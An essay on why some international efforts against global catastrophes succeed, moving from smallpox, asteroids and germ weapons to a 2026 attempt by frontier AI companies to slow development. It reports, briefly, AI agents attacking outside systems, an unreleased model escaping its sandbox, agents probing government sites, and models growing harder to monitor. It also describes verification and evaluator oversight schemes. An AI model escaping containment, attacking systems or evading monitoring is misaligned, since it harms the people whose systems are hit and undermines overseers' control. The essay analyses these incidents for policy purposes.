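Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. When WHO began its intensified campaign in 1967, the disease was still established in about 30 countries, and any one of them could have reinfected the others. Despite the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States sent money and experts. Health workers searched for cases and vaccinated everyone around each one. International commissions certified a country as free of smallpox only after two years without a case. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and an infection from a laboratory in England caused the last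 known death a year later.

The biology of smallpox helped the campaign. The virus infects only humans, its rash is easy to recognise, and one dose of a vaccine that withstands heat gives years of protection. Polio has been harder to eradicate because most people who catch it have no symptoms, so the virus can spread for months before anyone notices. Health agencies began a similar campaign against polio in 1988, with far more money, and still haven't finished.

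Dealing with asteroids requires much less cooperation. In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, the ones most likely to cause a global disaster, and NASA had done so by about 2011. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90 per cent of those over 140 metres by 2020, but fewer than half had been found even by 2025. A space telescope meant to speed up the search is due for launch in 2027 or 2028.

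In 2022, NASA's DART mission deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The impact changed its 12-hour orbit by about 33 minutes. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success.

Astronomers have also agreed in advance when to raise an alarm. Their warning network notifies governments about any object over 10 metres wide that has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, passed that threshold for a possible impact in 2032. The estimate climbed to 3.1 per cent in February, then fell to almost nothing within a week. Such a rise is normal because new measurements can rule out other paths before they rule out an impact. If the Earth is one of a hundred equally likely places where an asteroid might pass, and new measurements rule out seventy of the others, the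 chance of a hit rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 30. A better measurement can then rule out the Earth as well. Because the rule was public, astronomers could issue the alert and withdraw it without looking foolish.

### Germ weapons, pandemics and mirror life

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, signed it, and then expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon after helping to eradicate the disease. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

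In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching countries that cheated. The objection has some merit, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment.

A country that suspects a violation can call a meeting of members or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, accusing Ukraine and the United States, but the meeting reached no consensus and the Council rejected an investigation, largely for lack of evidence (Sundaram and Mani, 2025, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*). Although Russia's charges deserved to be rejected, even a well-founded complaint against Russia would fail, because Russia can veto the Council's decisions. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify the convention, which may help if governments agree on what information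 it may access.

COVID gave governments a strong reason to improve their rules on natural outbreaks. WHO's existing regulations are legally binding, but nobody enforces them. Sundaram and Mani cite a finding that many countries applied them only in part or deliberately ignored them. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement with no votes against, though the United States, which was leaving the organisation, took no part.

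The WHO pandemic agreement left the hardest bargain to an annex. Countries that find a dangerous virus would share samples quickly, and drug companies that joined the scheme would make a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that free. Poorer countries have good reason to insist on getting a share of these products. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. The annex is still unfinished. Countries can't sign the agreement until it is done, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

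Scientists are trying to prevent mirror life before it exists. The molecules of living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same ones. A bacterium built from their mirror images might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and have few natural enemies. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* that nobody should make one unless new evidence shows that it would be safe. They thought the ability to make one was at least ten years away. In 2025, a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium.

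It is too early to call the warning against mirror bacteria a success, since nobody could have made one yet anyway. The warning came at a promising time, because few careers and no industries depend on the work. But a warning from colleagues may not be enough once making mirror bacteria becomes easy. Most geneticists opposed editing human embryos that would be born, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that babies had been born from embryos he had edited.

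### What the successes had in common

Visible harm is the weakest of the usual explanations for why some international efforts succeed. COVID killed millions of people, but the pandemic agreement that followed isn't in force. The asteroid survey has gone well even though no asteroid has destroyed a city in living memory. The United States banned CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and although the hole frightened the public, scientists had not yet proved its cause when governments signed the ozone treaty.

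Having few actors helps, but it is neither essential nor sufficient. DuPont and a few competitors were easier to regulate than millions of refrigerator owners would have been. But the smallpox campaign succeeded even though it had to reach remote villages in dozens of countries, and New START expired with only two governments involved.

Having a substitute for a weapon does not guarantee that a country will give the weapon up. President Nixon gave up American germ weapons in 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it secretly continued its germ weapons program after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

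A leading state's self-interest explains more of these results. The United States expected to gain from protecting the ozone layer, ending smallpox, finding asteroids and keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. It had also decided that it was better off without biological weapons, but that did not restrain the Soviet Union. A powerful state acting in its own interest can get an agreement started and pay for much of the work, but its rivals may still break their promises.

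Agreements between rivals seem to depend most on whether outsiders can see a violation before the violator benefits from it. Outsiders could count missiles and measure gases, but they couldn't see inside Soviet germ laboratories. Detection also isn't enough without a response. China's government had reasons to close illegal CFC factories once the world knew about them, but North Korea wanted a bomb more than it feared the consequences of being caught.

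With only eight cases, the successes could share a feature by chance, so I would put more weight on pairs of cases that are alike in most respects. The smallpox and polio campaigns were similar, but the diseases differed in how easily health workers could spot an infection. Montreal and Kyoto both dealt with gases that spread through the whole atmosphere and do much of their harm to later generations, but the agreements differed in what the United States stood to gain and in how they treated outsiders. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, thinks that even this comparison plays down important differences between the two problems, and he doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable. He is right that fossil fuels are much more central to an economy than refrigerants. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of the United States acting alone on ozone by a factor of 60, the true benefits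 would still have exceeded the cost.

### Easy cases and good luck

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance is often poor evidence that a treaty changed behaviour, because governments mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway. The Montreal Protocol on ozone partly fits this argument. The United States had reason to act alone, a few companies made most of the chemicals, and other gases worked about as well in aerosol cans. But governments went from a 50 per cent cut to a complete ban within a few years, and poorer countries accepted limits they had first refused. The treaty made further cooperation easier, even if it began with an easy problem.

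Famous cases are also a biased sample. Sundaram and Mani cite a wider survey of global catastrophic risks by Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, which found that international law covers several of these risks, but usually inadequately and often with no clear means of enforcement. By that measure, the Biological Weapons Convention is more typical than the Montreal Protocol.

The absence of nuclear war is harder to interpret, because it can't be compared with anything. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since then, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would have been 46 per cent. At 2 per cent it would have been 21 per cent, and at 3 per cent about 10 per cent. So the record is compatible with very good management, but also with a risk so high that there would probably be a nuclear war in the next 77 years.

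The details of the near misses are worrying. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. No treaty had arranged for Arkhipov to be on the submarine. Both incidents could still count as evidence that the safeguards worked, since neither man could have started a war by himself and other people might have stopped it later.

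It is easier to argue that arms control has reduced the damage a nuclear war would do than that it, rather than luck, has prevented one. A war fought with 12,000 warheads would probably kill fewer people than one fought with 70,000, though it could still burn enough cities for the smoke to ruin harvests around the world.

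## The 2026 effort to slow frontier AI

Most arms control began after the weapons existed, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, spent much of 2026 discussing whether to hold back before they built something they couldn't control. At the start of that year, one of them withdrew a promise to hold back.

### A promise withdrawn and a letter signed

Anthropic had a policy that set out the precautions required at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have the next level's precautions ready before its models reached that level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a result of more than two years' experience. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME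 it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The decision is understandable, because a company that stops alone is like the townsman who works on a dike that nobody else finishes. But it also removed one of the few public reasons rivals had to expect restraint from Anthropic.

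In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers pause together. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Governments can move faster when they already have the power to act. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

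In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had attacked outside computer systems. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed on 28 July. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" in AI research done largely by AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the letter didn't call for a pause.

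A request for tools to slow AI development is easier to sign than a request to stop, because people can agree that the tools would be useful without agreeing on when to use them. The letter therefore showed that many insiders were worried, but not how much of a slowdown they would accept.

### September's essay and the White House accord

By 11 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought the companies might struggle to agree. The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the July incident,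 but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would spend more time making each model safe. Amodei thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

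Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described this as a rare moment of agreement, though other forces were still pushing the companies to go faster.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for companies to set up four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

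Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It covers how companies supervise themselves but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so a signatory could double its pace without breaking the accord. A company deciding whether to slow down would therefore learn very little from it about whether the others would do the same.

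### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI slowed its frontier training, at least for a while. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI soon paused training again, after its agents probed government sites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the second pause in three months.

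| What changed | Why | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks | Export controls | Every customer |
| OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers | Pressure from officials | Every customer |
| OpenAI paused frontier training twice | Its own decision, after incidents | Mostly OpenAI |
| Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | Its own decision, after incidents | Mostly Anthropic |

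The government had forced the changes that outsiders could easily check, which affected releases. The voluntary changes happened inside the companies, so outsiders largely had to trust the companies' own accounts of them. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so safety may not have been its only reason for going slower.

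In mid-August, the frontier AI companies all seemed unusually quiet. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. If rivals were holding back because OpenAI had, this would be the best evidence so far that restraint can spread between companies. But they may have been waiting for the White House, which was planning to vet frontier models before release, or may have had nothing ready.

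The lull didn't last. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that on 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic also released stronger models that autumn. Releases are an imperfect measure, because a company can release a model months after it finishes training. Still, there is no sign that the frontier as a whole moved more slowly after September than before.

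### Outsiders inside the laboratories

The clearest change since September is that outside evaluators can see more of what the companies are doing. In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

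Insiders sometimes know about a danger long before the public does. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator working in OpenAI's offices might have heard about those warnings.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine anyone. His objection is decisive if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game, a credible report that a rival is holding back could be enough for a company to hold back too, even without the threat of a fine.

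Evaluators also have to measure the right thing. In early December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that the two companies were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed about how to measure that improvement and when to slow down. Amodei has publicly proposed limiting the speed of progress, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company could stay within the speed limit and still eventually exceed the capability limit.

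### Checking a limit on training

Governments that didn't trust each other would need more than a few visitors in an office to verify compliance. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so satellites can find the largest sites. But they can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

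Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check whether developers are following rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

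Suppose a country declares a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was used in the run. But if the 10,000 chips were never declared, inspecting the declared ones won't reveal the run, so inspectors need to know where all the chips are. They also need snapshots that the chips' owner can't forge.

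A limit on computing power also weakens as training methods improve. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, a developer that stays within a fixed limit can do the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years. This matters especially if AI does the research, since the danger Amodei describes could come from new methods as well as from larger training runs. Inspectors would then need to monitor what researchers and their AI agents were working on, which is much harder without learning a company's secrets.

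The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that AI models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. An evaluator may therefore be able to confirm that a company waited before using a model, but not that the model was safe when the wait ended.

### Proposals, bills and declarations

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to pace the frontier. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company would otherwise produce such a model every four months, the wait would reduce its output from three a year to about two. The effect would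 be smaller if its staff could do other useful work on the next model during the wait.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals by members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, long after the 6 to 12 months that Amodei was worried about in September.

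International declarations have been weaker. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

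Altman had already told the UN Security Council that developers should delay training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong" case that people would stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). He didn't need anyone's permission to apply this demanding standard at OpenAI.

### The law against agreeing

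American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a deal to slow down AI could count as such an agreement. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would make buildings unsafe. There are good reasons for the law to be strict. In 1969, for example, the government sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case.

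Six days after Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The suit treats the company leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, because competitors can behave alike without one, so friendly replies to an essay look like weak evidence. A signed document with dates and speed limits would be much stronger. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep any understanding vague, which leaves each of them with little reason to trust the others.

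Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, since competitors can defend sharing a safety test more easily than agreeing on when to train their next models. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

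Companies have some safer options. They can lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and complying with it would not require a private agreement. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve certain voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Neither option would help with a developer in another country. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private deal between American companies, but Congress could remove that obstacle.

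On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies for continuing to develop frontier AI. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, and cited warnings from the companies' own leaders. Within the previous two months, companies had also been sued for supporting a slowdown.

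### Investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised about $81 billion. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* put the company's value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. Basu notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI put off its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

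Most of that value depends on profits that Anthropic hasn't earned yet. If they all arrived a year late, and investors discounted future profits at 10 per cent a year, the company would be worth about 9 per cent less, a loss of some $160 billion. This assumes that every competitor also waits a year. Investors would lose much more if Anthropic waited alone, because it could lose some of its customers for good.

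Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. The Center for AI Safety made a similar complaint in a statement on 18 November, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about.

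Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions may not be the best thing to offer investors. If so, slowing down together could save every company money. Those savings would make an agreement easier to keep, but they would also make it look more like a cartel. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't oblige them to slow down.

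### China

TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China had called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic". Amodei wants international coordination on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on advanced chips, and he says a coordinated slowdown need not end the American lead. China's reaction is understandable, because accepting those terms would mean agreeing to stay behind. China has stayed out of nuclear arms talks for a similar reason.

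The governments have still made some progress. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House said the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents, and ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) added that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should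 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

These measures could stop an accident from turning into a war, because a government that can call its rival is less likely to mistake a runaway AI system for an attack. But none of them limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either inspect the other's laboratories. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved.

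In public, Xi has supported common rules more than Trump has. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Trump opposing global regulation in Shenzhen while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi's statements are weak evidence about what China would do, because the country that is behind in AI gains most if the country ahead accepts limits.

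A purely American slowdown could last for a while before China caught up. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese companies keep going at the Americans' old speed. The lead would be gone in a year, which is the low end of the extra time Amodei hopes for. It might last longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and could slow down when the Americans did.

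### The case against a coordinated slowdown

David Sacks has replied that companies which want to slow down are free to do so now. He is legally right, because antitrust law restricts agreements and doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can survive a short pause. His reply is also a fair test of the companies' sincerity. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading company slows down alone if the risk is high enough. If Anthropic was ahead in September, its decision to continue suggests that it thought the risk was below that level, or that it wasn't counting all the harm to others. Amodei would answer that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

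But the freedom to slow down alone doesn't help a company that would find slowing down worthwhile only if others did it too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July the companies' view that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

Sacks also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics also fear a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as others were catching up. The waiting period might have this effect. If companies produce a model every four months, a competitor one model behind is four months behind. If everyone has to wait another 60 to 90 days for each model, that competitor is six or seven months behind.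 If only frontier companies have to wait, it catches up faster. Whether the rule protects the leaders therefore depends on whom it covers, and legislators could exempt smaller developers. California's AI safety law, SB 53, already limits its strictest requirements to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

In their November essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse. A hospital that can keep working when its computers go down is safer no matter who built the AI that attacked them. A country can pay for such measures without its rivals' cooperation, so resilience is much easier to supply than mutual restraint, and it still helps if every attempt at restraint fails.

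They may be right that resilience is the most neglected defence, but it doesn't replace slowing down. If institutions adapt slowly, faster progress in AI gives them less time to prepare for each new danger. Resilience also works best against damage that people can repair afterwards, so it would be little help against an AI system that took control of the institutions responsible for recovery.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

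The situation among the leading American companies looks more like an assurance game than the Axios headline suggests. Anthropic let evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed a month later. The two companies now share data on their progress. OpenAI has also paused training twice without a promise from its rivals. A company that wanted to race regardless of what the others did would have had less reason to take these steps, though good publicity and fear of regulation could explain some of them.

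These steps required fairly little sacrifice, however, and no company has yet given up a large lead. The disagreement about when to slow down is also a bad sign. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had good reason to free ride when they didn't know where the danger began, and the companies don't know either. The assurance game they seem to be playing over inspections and short pauses could therefore turn into a prisoner's dilemma once restraint required a large sacrifice.

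The number of companies also matters. Five developers of frontier models signed the White House accord. Suppose a slowdown works only if all five join, and each company thinks every other has an independent 90 per cent chance of joining. Each then has about a 66 per cent expectation that the other four will all join. That is enough to make joining worthwhile with the payoffs in the first assurance game described at the start, which required 50 per cent, but not with those in Skyrms's lecture, which required 75. A law binding all five could remove this doubt.

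It may be too early to apply either game to the US and Chinese governments. Both games assume that each player would rather have everyone hold back than have everyone race, and Trump's statements give little sign that he would. If he thinks the danger is small and the benefits of winning are large, better inspections won't change his choice. China's preferences are harder to judge because nobody has offered it a slowdown that would also let it catch up.
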